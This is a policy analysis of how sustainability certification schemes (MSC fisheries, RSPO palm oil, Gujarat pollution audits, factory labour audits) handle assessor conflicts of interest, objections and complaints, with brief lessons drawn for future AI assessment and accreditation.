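SGS gave the lowest scores in the early years and Moody the highest. The gap between them was 4.6 points, almost a quarter of the range above the pass mark of 80. SGS certified only four fisheries in this period, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two assessors do not overlap. Stakeholders objected to three of SGS's four early audits. SGS did only four more audits by November 2015, while Moody came to dominate the market.

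Auld and Renckens consider it possible that fisheries avoided SGS because it was strict. However, people usually object because they think a fishery has got off too lightly, so a strict assessor should attract fewer objections. SGS drew objections in three out of four cases, which suggests that its clients were unusually contentious. Across the scheme, low-scoring fisheries are more likely to draw objections, so difficult clients could explain both SGS's low scores and its disputes. Auld and Renckens warn that their averages do not account for which fisheries choose which assessors. SGS may also have decided that the work was not worth the trouble.

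The later figures fit less well with the idea that lenient assessors win more business. Food Certification became the second-largest assessor while giving lower scores than Moody. It was also about ten months faster, which may have mattered more to fisheries. A quick audit may reflect an experienced team, a simple fishery or careless work, and it is impossible to tell which from the averages.

Confidential pre-audits, which 389 fisheries took between 2006 and 2012, also make leniency hard to judge, because the worst fisheries can drop out before a formal audit begins. Strict assessors could therefore still pass most of the fisheries they audit. The MSC also didn't need to relax its standard to attract the many fisheries that came after 2006, because the supermarkets' promises had made the same certificate more valuable.

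Moody's took longer to complete audits in the years when it had the most of them. Specialists who understood both the MSC's rules and a particular species or region were scarce, so a busy assessor could sign a contract faster than it could staff a team. In *Time to certify*, Renckens and Auld (2022) returned to the same 312 fisheries to explain why some waited much longer than others. Fisheries with more to improve did take longer. But more of the variation was associated with the experience of the assessor and the lead member of the team, and with stakeholders' objections, according to Carleton University's *SPPA Professor Graeme Auld and Stefan Renckens Publish a Paper*. Two equally sustainable fisheries could therefore reach the market at quite different times because they had hired different assessors.

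### Objecting to a certificate

From 2001 until early 2025, lawyers adjudicated objections to MSC certificates. Objectors had to object within 15 working days of the assessor's final report and usually had to pay a fee. The maximum fee was £15,000 until August 2010, when the MSC cut it to £5,000, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (2010).

An adjudicator from the MSC's roster first decided whether the objection had a reasonable chance of success. If it did, the assessor had to respond, and the adjudicator encouraged the two sides to settle. If they could not agree, the adjudicator ruled, usually after a hearing, and could confirm the decision or send it back to the assessor.

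The adjudicator reviewed the assessor's decision rather than deciding whether the fishery was sustainable. Under the rules that Christian and colleagues reprint, the adjudicator could send a decision back if a serious irregularity had affected its fairness. The adjudicator could also do so if the assessor had made a mistake about an important fact or failed to consider important information, and this had affected the outcome. Otherwise, the objector had to show that "no reasonable certification body" could have given the score. Courts often review government decisions in a similar way, by asking whether an official could reasonably have made the decision rather than whether the judge would have made it.

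This approach respects the assessor's expertise and stops each objection from becoming a second full audit, but it also lets a doubtful but defensible score stand. *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* argues that the MSC chose the wrong question and that objections should deal with the biology. It notes that the official biographies of only two of the MSC's four adjudicators mentioned experience in fisheries management.

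The Pacific hake fishery shows what the narrower question can leave out. In 2008 the American and Canadian authorities set the highest catch limits ever for hake, although the stock had fallen sharply since the 1980s. Canadian scientists took the unusual step of writing a minority report against the limits, and a new stock assessment in 2009 supported their view. The new assessment came out during the MSC audit, and the assessor left it out. The conservation group Oceana and the Monterey Bay Aquarium objected. The adjudicator ruled that the assessor was entitled to ignore a study published during the audit, and added that the fishery could have passed even with the new figures. The ruling may have been correct under the MSC's rules, but shoppers would probably have wanted the assessor to consider the study.

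Christian and colleagues reviewed 19 formal objections filed between 2001 and 2011. Only one, against Faroese mackerel, ended with the fishery not being certified. The other objections concerned 17 fisheries, all of which the assessors went on to certify. These made up 12% of the certified fisheries with available data, but 35% of the certified catch. Christian and colleagues conclude that the MSC's principles are too lenient and leave assessors and adjudicators too much discretion.

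Several of its authors worked for organisations that had filed objections and lost, including Greenpeace, Oceana and the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition. The paper's 35% figure also depends heavily on one fishery, Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands pollock, which accounts for more than half of the contested catch in its list. The objection to that fishery dated from 2004. Still, some of the rulings and guidance the paper quotes are hard to defend to a layperson. Objectors pointed out that courts had found the management of Gulf of Alaska pollock in breach of national law, and the MSC later explained that "respect for laws is different to compliance with laws".

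The MSC counts success differently. By its later tally, stakeholders had objected in 46 completed assessments since 2001, and four out of five of these assessments changed as a result. Two fisheries failed to get certified. After a hearing, adjudicators dismissed just over 10% of objections without any change to the assessment. When conservation groups objected to the certification of North Sea brown shrimp, the fishery agreed to do more to protect habitats and to test ways of releasing unwanted catch under water. In Chile, after a dispute over albatross deaths, the hake fishery accepted recommendations on equipment that keeps seabirds away from the cables.

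These counts are compatible because objections rarely stop a certificate but often change a score or add a condition (a specific improvement that the fishery must make within a set time). SkeenaWild's *Alaska salmon fishery objection dismissal 'seriously undermines' MSC credibility*, published after an adjudicator rejected objections to the recertification of Alaska salmon, quotes conservationists who say that about 95% of objections are dismissed. That is an overstatement if "dismissed" means that nothing changed, but it closely matches the share of contested fisheries that still got certified, 44 out of 46. Whether the procedure works therefore depends on its purpose, since it has been fairly good at improving certificates but has hardly ever prevented one.

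Some of the gains may come as much from delay as from argument. An objection could delay the label by up to nine months, so a fishery had good reason to accept an extra condition even if it expected to win. Objectors also tend to attack the lowest-scoring indicators, perhaps because the evidence there is weakest or because a small change in the score would do the most damage.

Not everyone could afford to use the objection procedure. The Danish Society for Nature Conservation withdrew an objection to a mussel fishery because of the cost. Allan Hansen, a Danish citizen worried about mussel dredging, objected alone but did not pay the fee, and the certificate stood.

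Other objectors had more money and sometimes a commercial interest. Marine Scotland, the Scottish government's fisheries authority, brought the successful case against Faroese mackerel after the Faroe Islands left international negotiations and set their own catch limits. In a dispute over Russian pollock, SeafoodSource's *MSC sends pollock decision back to Moody Marine* reports that the adjudicator upheld a challenge from the At-Sea Processors Association, an American industry group whose members also fish for pollock. Competitors do not always win, and some tuna companies' associations lost when they challenged a Pacific skipjack fishery. But competitors can pay for experts and have a reason to read long audit reports. A complaint system that relies on competitors will tend to miss bad certificates that don't hurt any of them.

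### The MSC's income from its label

Critics of the assessors' incentives later questioned the MSC's own. Fisheries pay assessors, not the MSC, for certification. The MSC earns licence fees when companies put its logo on fish. These fees grew quickly, from 7% of its budget in 2006 to about half in 2011, according to Christian and colleagues. By 2016 they brought in £11 million a year, about 73% of its income, according to SeafoodSource's *Leaked WWF report levels harsh criticism of MSC*.

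In that leaked 2016 report, WWF, a co-founder of the MSC, argued that the fees conflicted with the MSC's role as an impartial standard setter. It was particularly angry about Indian Ocean tuna. According to Innovation Forum's *Certification all at sea?*, WWF believed that no tuna fishery there should meet the MSC standard and accused assessors of having "repeatedly disregarded facts".

The MSC denied any conflict of interest, saying that it made no profit from certifying fisheries and that retailers decided how much fish to sell with the logo. Both points are true, but they don't really address WWF's concern. Retailers can put the logo only on certified fish, so the MSC earns more when assessors certify more, even though no fishery pays it for a certificate. This conflict resembles FSC's interest in growth but is more directly tied to income.

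WWF called the document an unreviewed draft that did not represent its official view. It also said that the draft reflected its understanding of problems in Indian Ocean tuna certification, and that it still considered the MSC the best seafood scheme available. The draft described the evidence for the financial charge as "circumstantial". Showing that money had influenced the MSC would take internal records or a clear link between licence income and decisions about the rules. ISEAL, the association of sustainability standards, could have investigated a complaint, but the MSC was a member and until shortly before had supplied one of ISEAL's board members.

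### ASI becomes the investigator

The MSC began a broad review of its assurance system in 2018. That September, its chief executive, Rupert Howes, appeared before a committee of British MPs. Sustain's *Seafood certification to be improved* (2018) reports that the MSC admitted its certification "isn't perfect" and promised to govern assessors better. The MSC made its main change to the objections process on February 27, 2025, when it introduced a new procedure as a 12-month pilot.

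At the start, an independent adjudicator now checks only whether the objector is entitled to object. ASI's technical experts then decide how to handle each point and, where necessary, investigate whether the assessor followed the rules. ASI publishes its findings, and the assessor has to respond and correct its report before deciding on the certificate. ASI can still refer a dispute to the adjudicator, but the MSC expects hearings only in exceptional cases. It expects most objections to take two or three months.

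This fixes several of the old problems. Objectors should need lawyers less, and fisheries specialists will examine the scores. ASI can also use what it learns from an objection when supervising the assessor's other audits, which an adjudicator could not do. Speed matters more as the scheme grows, and the MSC recorded 115 recertifications in its latest reporting year, the most ever, according to MSC's *Annual report 2026 summary* (2026).

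But ASI is now judging companies that it accredited. An objection that exposes a badly run assessor may also expose poor supervision by ASI, so ASI has some reason to find a small error rather than a large one. Assessors also pay ASI. The old adjudicators were not entirely independent either, since they came from the MSC's roster, but they had not approved the firms whose work they reviewed. Faster decisions also reduce the pressure that objectors can exert through delay, which may lead to fewer of the settlements that the MSC often cites.

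To show that ASI could do the job, the MSC cites ASI's analysis of 50 earlier objections, which matched the adjudicators' decisions more than 95% of the time. If that counts only whether the fishery got its certificate, the figure is weak evidence, because someone who rejected every objection would have matched about as often. A blind test on the individual scoring disputes would be much more convincing.

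The new rules also limit what objectors can argue. Objectors can challenge an assessor's reasons for a score, but not the standard itself, and must normally rely on information the assessor received during the assessment. This is fair to assessors, who should not have to answer for rules they did not write or evidence they never saw. But conservation groups have to do their research before they know whether the assessor will make a mistake.

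One early user was the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC), which objected on March 2, 2026 to the recertification of the Antarctic krill fishery (ASOC, *Antarctic Coalition Objects to MSC Certification of Antarctic Krill Fishery*, 2026). Its director is Claire Christian, the first author of the 2013 review. ASOC also has ties to the industry through a research fund that it set up in 2015 with the krill company Aker and that Aker helps to finance (SeafoodSource, *Aker, NGO coalition to continue research collaboration*). ASOC objected anyway, so working with a company need not silence a critic. But even the outsiders in this field often know the insiders well.

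Objectors who dislike the standard now have to wait for the MSC to revise it, and a revision is under way. Stakeholders complained that the 2022 version was unclear and hard to audit. In its terms of reference for the revision, the MSC (2025) lists "systemic inconsistencies" in how people interpret or apply its rules as one reason for acting outside the normal review cycle. Assessors are helping to develop and test the changes, together with fisheries and environmental groups, according to *MSC seeks feedback on fisheries standards* (Strong, 2026). ASI usually checks whether the new requirements are clear enough to audit.

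Assessors use the audit standard, so the MSC has good reason to consult them when rewriting it. But the MSC also wants the standard to suit assessors' "business models", and the requirements that suit an assessor's business may be the ones that are cheap to check. The MSC's board has the final say. The public consultation runs until December 8, 2026, and the MSC plans to publish the new standard in September 2027.

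## Palm oil certification: complaints against growers and their assessors

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) lets anyone with an interest in a plantation complain at any time, and the complaint may lead to an on-site investigation. An objector to a fishery's MSC certificate, by contrast, can act only at a fixed point, just after the assessor finishes its report. The RSPO's members include growers, traders, manufacturers, retailers, banks and campaign groups, and by 2020 it put its share of the world's palm oil at 19%.

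RSPO dates from 2004, when the industry faced severe criticism for destroying rainforests and driving people off their land. A grower that wants a certificate hires an assessor to check a mill and the plantations that supply it. ASI, the accreditor that FSC and the MSC use, has supervised these assessors since 2014. A grower must obtain the free, prior and informed consent of local communities before planting on land they have rights to. Villagers know whether they really agreed, but an assessor on a short visit may struggle to tell.

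### From complaint to sanction

RSPO's secretariat, its permanent staff, receives and screens every complaint. RSPO amended the 2017 procedure a year later (RSPO, 2018). Complainants send a form with their evidence and can ask RSPO to withhold their names. The secretariat normally has 30 working days to decide whether the allegations would breach RSPO's rules if they were true. If so, it gives the company 14 working days to reply and sets up a panel within 30 working days.

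The Complaints Panel has three or five people from RSPO's membership, whom the secretariat draws from a list. They must declare that they have no compromising professional, financial or personal ties to either side, and they normally stay anonymous. The panel can visit the plantation, interview witnesses and ask for independent investigators. It can also order a company to stop clearing land during the case. The two sides may negotiate or try mediation at any stage.

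The panel only has to finish its investigation within a "reasonable time", so a case has no overall deadline. Once the investigation closes, the panel has 60 working days to decide. It can warn the company, order it to correct the breach, or suspend or expel it from RSPO, but it can't award the complainant money. Either side can appeal within 60 working days. An appeals panel of up to five people who weren't on the first panel then has 45 working days to reach a final decision, usually on the existing evidence.

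If the plantation already has a certificate, the secretariat refers the complaint to the assessor that issued it, to ASI, or to both. Under a directive from June 2018, RSPO may ask the assessor either to explain its earlier audits or to carry out a special audit with a new team and a different lead auditor. The new team still works for a company that has the grower as a client, and upholding the complaint may mean finding that this company issued a bad certificate.

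ASI accepts complaints about an assessor only after the complainant has tried to settle the matter with that assessor, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2019). Intertek's *Complaints and Grievances Procedure* (2021) follows the same order, with Intertek investigating first and ASI and RSPO coming in later. This lets an assessor correct simple mistakes quickly, but it also gives a dishonest one time to prepare before ASI gets involved.

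RSPO is poorly placed to hear complaints about itself. In 2012 the Indonesian communities of Kerunang and Entapang complained to RSPO about a subsidiary of Sime Darby, a large palm oil company. While that case was unresolved, they complained about RSPO to Switzerland's National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Their submission, *Kerunang Entapang specific instance OECD complaint*, used RSPO's breaches of its own rules as evidence that it had also breached the guidelines. Wielga and Harrison (2021), who studied RSPO's complaint system in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Non-State-Based Grievance Mechanisms in Providing Access to Remedy*, note that the two sides reportedly settled the OECD complaint. The 2012 complaint was still open in November 2020.

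### What assessors missed

In November 2015, the British campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) and the Malaysian organisation Grassroots published the first *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a report on RSPO's assessors. It contained nine case studies in which assessors had failed to spot problems such as labour abuses and violations of community rights, according to Eco-Business' *RSPO votes to tighten checks*. The Ecologist's *Sustainable palm oil?* quotes the report's finding that in some cases assessors were "colluding with plantation companies" to disguise violations.

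One case concerned Muara Tae, a community in Indonesian Borneo whose land overlapped with a plantation owned by First Resources, a Singapore company. RSPO requires growers to study an area's people and wildlife before planting, and an assessor then verifies the studies. First Resources' consultants knew about Muara Tae but left it out of their studies, and later blamed their sampling. They also did the studies after the company had started clearing land.

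The assessor, TÜV NORD Indonesia, approved the studies on the basis of a desk review alone. When EIA challenged this, TÜV NORD investigated by speaking to the company and the consultants, but again did not speak to the community. ASI eventually terminated TÜV NORD's RSPO accreditation.

Muara Tae gained much less. RSPO's panel confirmed that the company had broken the rules, and told it to keep off 892 hectares until the two sides agreed on boundaries. The community, which claimed about 4,300 hectares, objected to the facilitator RSPO had brought in and withdrew. RSPO then closed the case as "unresolved". Two other assessors later audited First Resources' certified mills. EIA found that their reports did not mention the conflict. One report stated that neither public sources nor RSPO's website had any information about land conflicts at the group's uncertified plantations.

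EIA and Grassroots picked cases that illustrated failures, and had brought some of the complaints themselves, so their work can't show how often assessors miss serious problems. The 2019 report also cites more useful figures from ASI. Assessors recorded 50% more nonconformities, and 90% more major ones, when ASI's staff accompanied them. This may be partly because ASI chooses to attend riskier audits, but assessors probably also look harder when someone is watching.

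An audit of PT REA Kaltim, another plantation company in Borneo, found 17 major nonconformities in 2018, when ASI was present. A year later the assessor found three. The company could have fixed the rest in the meantime. But assessors had known since 2016 that it had cleared land without the required study, and they did not record this as a nonconformity until ASI attended.

RSPO replied to the 2015 report that it took the claims very seriously. The same week, its members voted for a resolution that required it to monitor assessors and suspend poor ones. The task force RSPO set up to carry this out was supposed to finish by November 2016 but only held its first meeting that month. By its last update, the task force had completed 43% of its planned activities.

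EIA and Grassroots, which advised the task force, called it one of the worst-run groups RSPO had ever set up. But they credited ASI with improving assessors' work and praised a licensing scheme for the consultants who identify valuable habitats. The task force made no progress on how assessors are paid. It had asked for a paper on ways to separate assessors from the growers who hire them, but the consultant hired to write it advised against separation instead of setting out the options, and RSPO did not commission another study.

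### Twelve years at Long Teran Kanan

In 1997 four farmers from Long Teran Kanan, a community in the Malaysian state of Sarawak, went to court to claim customary rights over land on a plantation. IOI, a founding member of RSPO, bought into the plantation in 2006. According to a timeline by RSPO (2022), the High Court recognised the farmers' rights in 2010, and eleven campaign groups, including Grassroots, complained to RSPO about IOI the same year.

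IOI responded to the complaint with an "assessment" by Intertek, then called Moody, the firm that dominated fisheries certification. Intertek had a clear conflict of interest because it had certified IOI when the dispute was already known, and a finding in the villagers' favour would have cast doubt on its own work. Grassroots, which as a complainant was not neutral, also accused Intertek's staff of misleading villagers about why they had come. RSPO nevertheless posted the assessment on the page for the case, and the secretariat accepted that it was improper only after the complainants argued the point.

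Mediation failed in 2011. In 2013 the Court of Appeal reversed the farmers' victory, and the complaint moved to RSPO's mediation service. IOI says it made no significant progress there. Another attempt at mediation, led by the state government, failed in 2015. RSPO suspended IOI's certificates for some months in 2016. In 2017 the panel took charge of the case and told IOI to lead the search for a solution. Grassroots then began working with IOI and formally became an adviser on the plan in 2018.

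Several communities had claims to the land, some of which overlapped. The last community agreed to the plan in March 2019. On May 30, 2022, IOI's joint venture and eight communities signed a settlement. IOI (2022) reported that under the settlement the venture would give up 4,615 hectares, which the state government would reserve for the communities. The panel closed the complaint, although IOI still had to complete the handover.

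The complaint therefore achieved what 25 years of dispute, including a court case, had not. It helped that IOI wanted to remain in RSPO and that Grassroots stayed with the case for twelve years. A community without such an ally, or one facing a company whose customers don't ask for certificates, would have had much less leverage.

### Rulings without remedies

Wielga and Harrison reviewed the 55 complaints that had ended in a ruling or a settlement by February 2020 to see how often complainants end up better off. Of these, 39 concerned human rights, mostly disputes over land. They counted a remedy as effective if the violation stopped and the people affected regained their rights or received adequate reparation.

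| Outcome of human rights complaints | Number | Average length in months |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 11 | 16.4 |
| No ruling for the complainant | 18 | 17.2 |
| Ruling for the complainant, remedy received | 1 | 37 |
| Ruling for the complainant, remedy still outstanding | 3 | 59 |
| Ruling for the complainant, company or plantation left RSPO | 6 | 21.5 |

The Jogbahn Clan in Liberia had the one clear success. It complained in 2013 that Equatorial Palm Oil was about to take its land. After the panel ruled for the clan, the company stopped at the boundary and promised not to cross it without consent. Wielga and Harrison checked this on four visits over four years, and 89 community members took part in their group discussions. Clan members told them that the company had dismissed claimants who worked on its plantation, but the company denied this.

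In six other cases, the panel ruled against the company and the complainants got nothing. Three companies left RSPO, two sold the plantation to a non-member, and RSPO suspended the sixth, which apparently never tried to return. The panel's power ends when a company leaves, and a company can lose less by leaving than by giving back land. RSPO may still be better off without such members.

Only one of the ten favourable rulings led to a remedy, which is a poor record, but some of the other 38 complaints may also have done good. The terms of the 11 settlements are confidential, so Wielga and Harrison could not judge them, and the Long Teran Kanan settlement came after their study. Judging RSPO's effect also requires estimating how many conflicts would have been resolved without it. According to minutes published by RSPO (2025), the researcher Ward Berenschot told the Complaints Panel that RSPO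 membership and the presence of international campaign groups had doubled the chances of resolving land conflicts in Indonesia. This is encouraging, although companies that join RSPO may already be more willing to settle.

Macdonald and Balaton-Chrimes (2016) had earlier found significant gaps in RSPO's ability to resolve individual disputes, in *The Complaints System of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO)*. The United Nations has criteria for complaint systems of this kind, such as accessibility, transparency and predictability, and RSPO nevertheless meets more of them than most schemes. In a database of 45 schemes, it was one of four that published the number and status of complaints, published individual decisions and analysed the complaints they received. It was one of three that offered complainants both translation and an advocate or similar help. A new AI scheme could copy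 these features and still leave complainants without a remedy, so it would also need to record what happens after each ruling.

### How members can capture a complaint system

The panel draws its members from the organisations it judges. A grower who sits on it may compete with the accused company, sell to the same buyers or expect a similar complaint next year. The declaration of interests covers direct ties to the parties, but not the interest that all growers share in keeping the rules lenient. Campaign groups can also supply panel members, which helps to balance that shared interest. Anonymity protects the panel from pressure, but stops complainants from checking who is judging their complaints.

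A company that leaves RSPO escapes the ruling and stops paying membership fees, so RSPO has a financial reason to be lenient. EIA believes this discourages RSPO from imposing sanctions.

Delay usually favours the company, which can keep using the land. The Kapa community in Sumatra complained in 2014 about a subsidiary of Wilmar, the world's largest palm oil producer. The panel ruled for the community. Wilmar appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2017, but more than two years later it still held the land. EIA found in October 2019 that complaints took 700 days on average to close, close to Wielga and Harrison's average of just under two years. Few communities can sustain a case that long alone, and campaign groups or unions represented nearly all the successful complainants.

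Complainants can also face retaliation. The Kapa alleged that police had arrested members of the community and pressed them to drop the case. RSPO's rules let the panel punish a company that retaliates and continue an investigation after the complainant withdraws. The power to continue is especially useful because a company could otherwise end a case by frightening the complainant.

If the panel relies on the assessor's account of a certified plantation, villagers may have to disprove a professional audit report to win. They would then need their own experts, who in a small field may well have worked for the assessor. The panel can avoid some of these problems by using independent investigators, if it can find people without ties to the industry.

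Secrecy makes all these problems harder to detect. In 2017 RSPO brought a complaint in its own name against the plantation group Goodhope, after EIA and others objected to Goodhope's planting documents. According to EIA, one of Goodhope's companies had cleared 9,872 hectares in Papua, about 70% of its area. The original study had set aside 672 hectares for conservation, whereas a new one in 2018 identified 4,703. Yet RSPO required compensation for only 1,385 hectares and did not publish the analysis behind that number. It also refused to share its legal review, on the grounds that it was the complainant.

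There is a good case for some secrecy, because complainants may be in danger and companies may refuse to settle if they have to reveal what they paid. But RSPO could keep the terms of a settlement secret and still report whether the company complied.

### Reforms up to 2026

RSPO adopted its 2017 procedure after three public consultations. EIA welcomed the appeals process and the decision to send complaints about assessors to ASI. In 2018 RSPO created a unit to check that companies carry out its decisions, and its members passed a resolution to discourage companies from quitting or selling plantations to avoid a complaint. The panel can now finish a case after a company resigns, but it can then do no more to the company than recommend a public censure.

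The backlog has shrunk since October 2019, when EIA counted 38 open complaints. RSPO's *Minutes of the Complaints Panel meeting No.1/2025* (2025) list 20 active cases, more than half of them from the previous year and one from 2014. RSPO is probably handling cases faster, although it may also be getting fewer complaints or rejecting more. Its *Minutes of the Complaints Panel meeting No.11/2024* (2024) record 15 complaints received between January and November 2024, four of which had been rejected by then.

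In 2022 RSPO hired a consultancy, The Remedy Project, to review its complaints system. The consultancy's *Complaints and Appeals Procedures (CAP) 2017 Recommendations Report* (2025) proposes giving intake, screening, investigation and monitoring to separate staff. The officer who screens complaints would not report to the panel. RSPO would keep a list of vetted outside experts and limit assessors' role in investigations. These changes would make the process more independent, but the panel would still make the final decision.

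Two of the other proposals could make things harder for complainants. One would normally require them to try the company's own complaint procedure first, unless they could show that this would be futile, unfair or risky. The other would let them appeal only over misconduct or procedural errors, not because they thought the panel's decision was wrong. These limits would save time, but a village that has already spent years arguing with a company may not see the point of using its complaint procedure first.

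RSPO (2025) stresses that the review recognised it as a leader among similar schemes. RSPO took public comments on the proposals until March 2025. Later that year, the panel's agenda included expanding the panel and reviewing the procedure internally. RSPO's revised certification rules took effect on May 14, 2026.

Companies may still be able to avoid responsibility through their ownership structures. In *Why the RSPO's latest appeals decision puts the entire RSPO system* (2026), the campaign group Forest Peoples Programme criticised a decision about who controls a group of companies. It wants RSPO to hold a group responsible for every company the group controls in practice, even without formal ownership of the shares. Otherwise a grower could keep its certificates while a company it secretly controls clears the forest.

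### Information from outside the expert pool

A complaint can bring in information from people who have never worked for any assessor, whereas in fisheries certification a second assessor might employ the same specialists as the first. The people of Muara Tae knew without any training in auditing that a study of their land had left them out. Two further assessors did not correct the omission, so adding more professionals would not necessarily have helped.

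Complaints matter most when a field has few assessors. Users, workers and independent researchers could tell an AI accreditor where to look long before there are enough qualified people to repeat every assessment. Competent investigators are still needed and may have to come from the same small pool, but checking a specific allegation takes less work than a full audit. The accreditor also learns which assessors repeatedly miss problems.

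However, outsiders can report only what they can see, and somebody has to file the complaint. EIA pointed out in 2015 that Triputra Agro Persada, an Indonesian grower, had expanded its plantations by about 50,000 hectares without submitting the required planting documents. RSPO's secretariat did not open a case. Even when someone does complain, the company has often already cleared the forest.

Harm from AI can be much harder to see than a bulldozer clearing land. A user may notice that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but a job applicant may never learn that a faulty system rejected them. If a developer uses a model only inside the company, the public can't notice that the model has a dangerous capability. Only the developer's staff could complain, and they would need at least as much protection from retaliation as RSPO promises to villagers.

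## The Gujarat experiment: changing who pays and picks the auditor

FSC, the MSC and RSPO have all changed how they supervise assessors or handle complaints, but in all three schemes the assessed party still hires and pays its assessor. The environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat let a group of economists test whether audits became more honest when plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. The change applied to half the industrial plants in the trial. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their evidence is unusually direct because they chose the plants at random and had independent experts measure the pollution again.

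### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996, after government inspections failed to enforce pollution limits. Plants that might pollute heavily had to hire a private assessor every year. The assessor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Unlike audits of forests or fisheries, these audits were compulsory, and the Board could close a plant or have its electricity cut off.

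The court had anticipated conflicts of interest. An assessor could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the Board could strike off an assessor that filed inaccurate reports. But hardly anyone checked the assessors' work. Plants and assessors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). Plants that stayed under the old system during the trial reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many assessors were probably skipping some measurements.

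### The trial

The trial covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, a control group of 240 plants carried on as before, and the other 233 were audited under a new arrangement.

The researchers randomly assigned an assessor to each of these plants, and the plant had to accept it. They paid the assessor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so the plant could not bargain over the price or withhold payment. Staff from engineering colleges checked a random 20% of the assessors' readings by measuring the same pollutants in the same places. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the assessor.

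In the second year, the researchers also paid assessors for accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the back-check reading from the assessor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks, which put all the pollutants on one scale. They averaged these differences separately for water and air, then combined them:

accuracy score = (average water difference + average air difference) / 2

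A score of zero meant the assessor's readings matched the back-checks on average. The most accurate half of the assessors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

### More honest reports, cleaner water

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants without warning their assessors. For particulates, a major air pollutant, assessors had reported 7% of the control plants as above the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. Assessors had reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. An assessor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in this range, because the plant passes without looking suspiciously clean.

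Across all pollutants, assessors at control plants reported about 85% of readings as within the limits, compared with 56% in the back-checks. The new arrangement cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5, reducing false reports of compliance by roughly 80%. Adjusting for plants that filed no audit report lowered the estimated reduction from 23 points to 19. Some false reporting continued under the new arrangement, with assessors putting 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

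Plants knew when the assessor was coming but not when the back-checkers were. A plant could have run its filters for the audit and switched them off afterwards, so an honest assessor would have recorded less pollution than the back-check. This may explain part of the gap at control plants, but it does not easily explain why so many readings fell just below the limit. Plants in both groups also knew their audit dates.

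Some assessors worked in both groups at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that these assessors' reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new arrangement. The arrangement therefore changed how the same firms reported, rather than just replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. A young field like AI assessment may also be able to get better work from the few assessors it has.

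About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants under the new arrangement. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' own research centre, gives a single 28% reduction for air and water pollutants, which hides this difference. A few extremely dirty control plants also affect the average. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think the high readings were genuine.

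The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution the most, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the way the Board punished plants, which gave those slightly over the limit little to fear from an honest report. The Board threatened closure or ordered a disconnection in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

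### What the trial cannot separate

The researchers tested the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They therefore cannot say how much of the improvement came from the random choice of assessor, the central payment or the back-checks. It would be useful to know the separate effects of changing who pays the assessor and who picks it, because a scheme might find it much easier to change one than both.

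The new fee was also nearly double the average price under the old system. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly raised an assessor's costs by about 26,000 rupees per audit, while its pay rose by 21,000. The higher fee made honest work affordable, but an assessor could still have made more money by inventing the readings. The researchers doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without back-checks.

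They also argue that the other parts depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its assessor, assessors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can bribe the assessor assigned to it. And random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the laboratory tests.

Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. When it began, at the start of the second year, the pollution levels that assessors reported under the new arrangement jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. But this compares reports before and after accuracy pay began, rather than randomly chosen groups with and without it. Some of the jump may also have come from feedback, because the researchers had used the first year's readings to show each assessor how they would measure accuracy.

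### What factory audits add

In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits. Assessors had certified its working conditions weeks earlier. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) give this example in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* to explain why they studied what assessors find and report. They analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. One large company did all the audits, checking factories against the labour standards of the brands they supplied.

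Every factory in the study had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory. They also adjusted for the size of the audit team and the factory's number of previous audits. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
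| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| One more training course for the best-trained member | 2% more |

The brands nearly always decided who paid, and interviews suggested that they didn't base this on the factory's record. The 8% difference is therefore reasonably good evidence that who pays matters. It is much smaller than the effect in Gujarat, but the Gujarat trial changed several things at once. Because all the audits came from one company, the figure also leaves out factories that sought a more lenient auditor. Short and colleagues had no back-checks, so they could count only the violations that auditors recorded.

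Training made a clearer difference than general education, since having a team member with a graduate degree had no detectable effect. Teams with a longer-serving member recorded more violations, though each extra year added less. Toffel, Short and Ouellet found no such effect in a related study, so the evidence is stronger for training than for experience. People the researchers interviewed suggested that women may find more violations partly because many factory workers are women, who talk more openly to female assessors, but the data can't confirm this.

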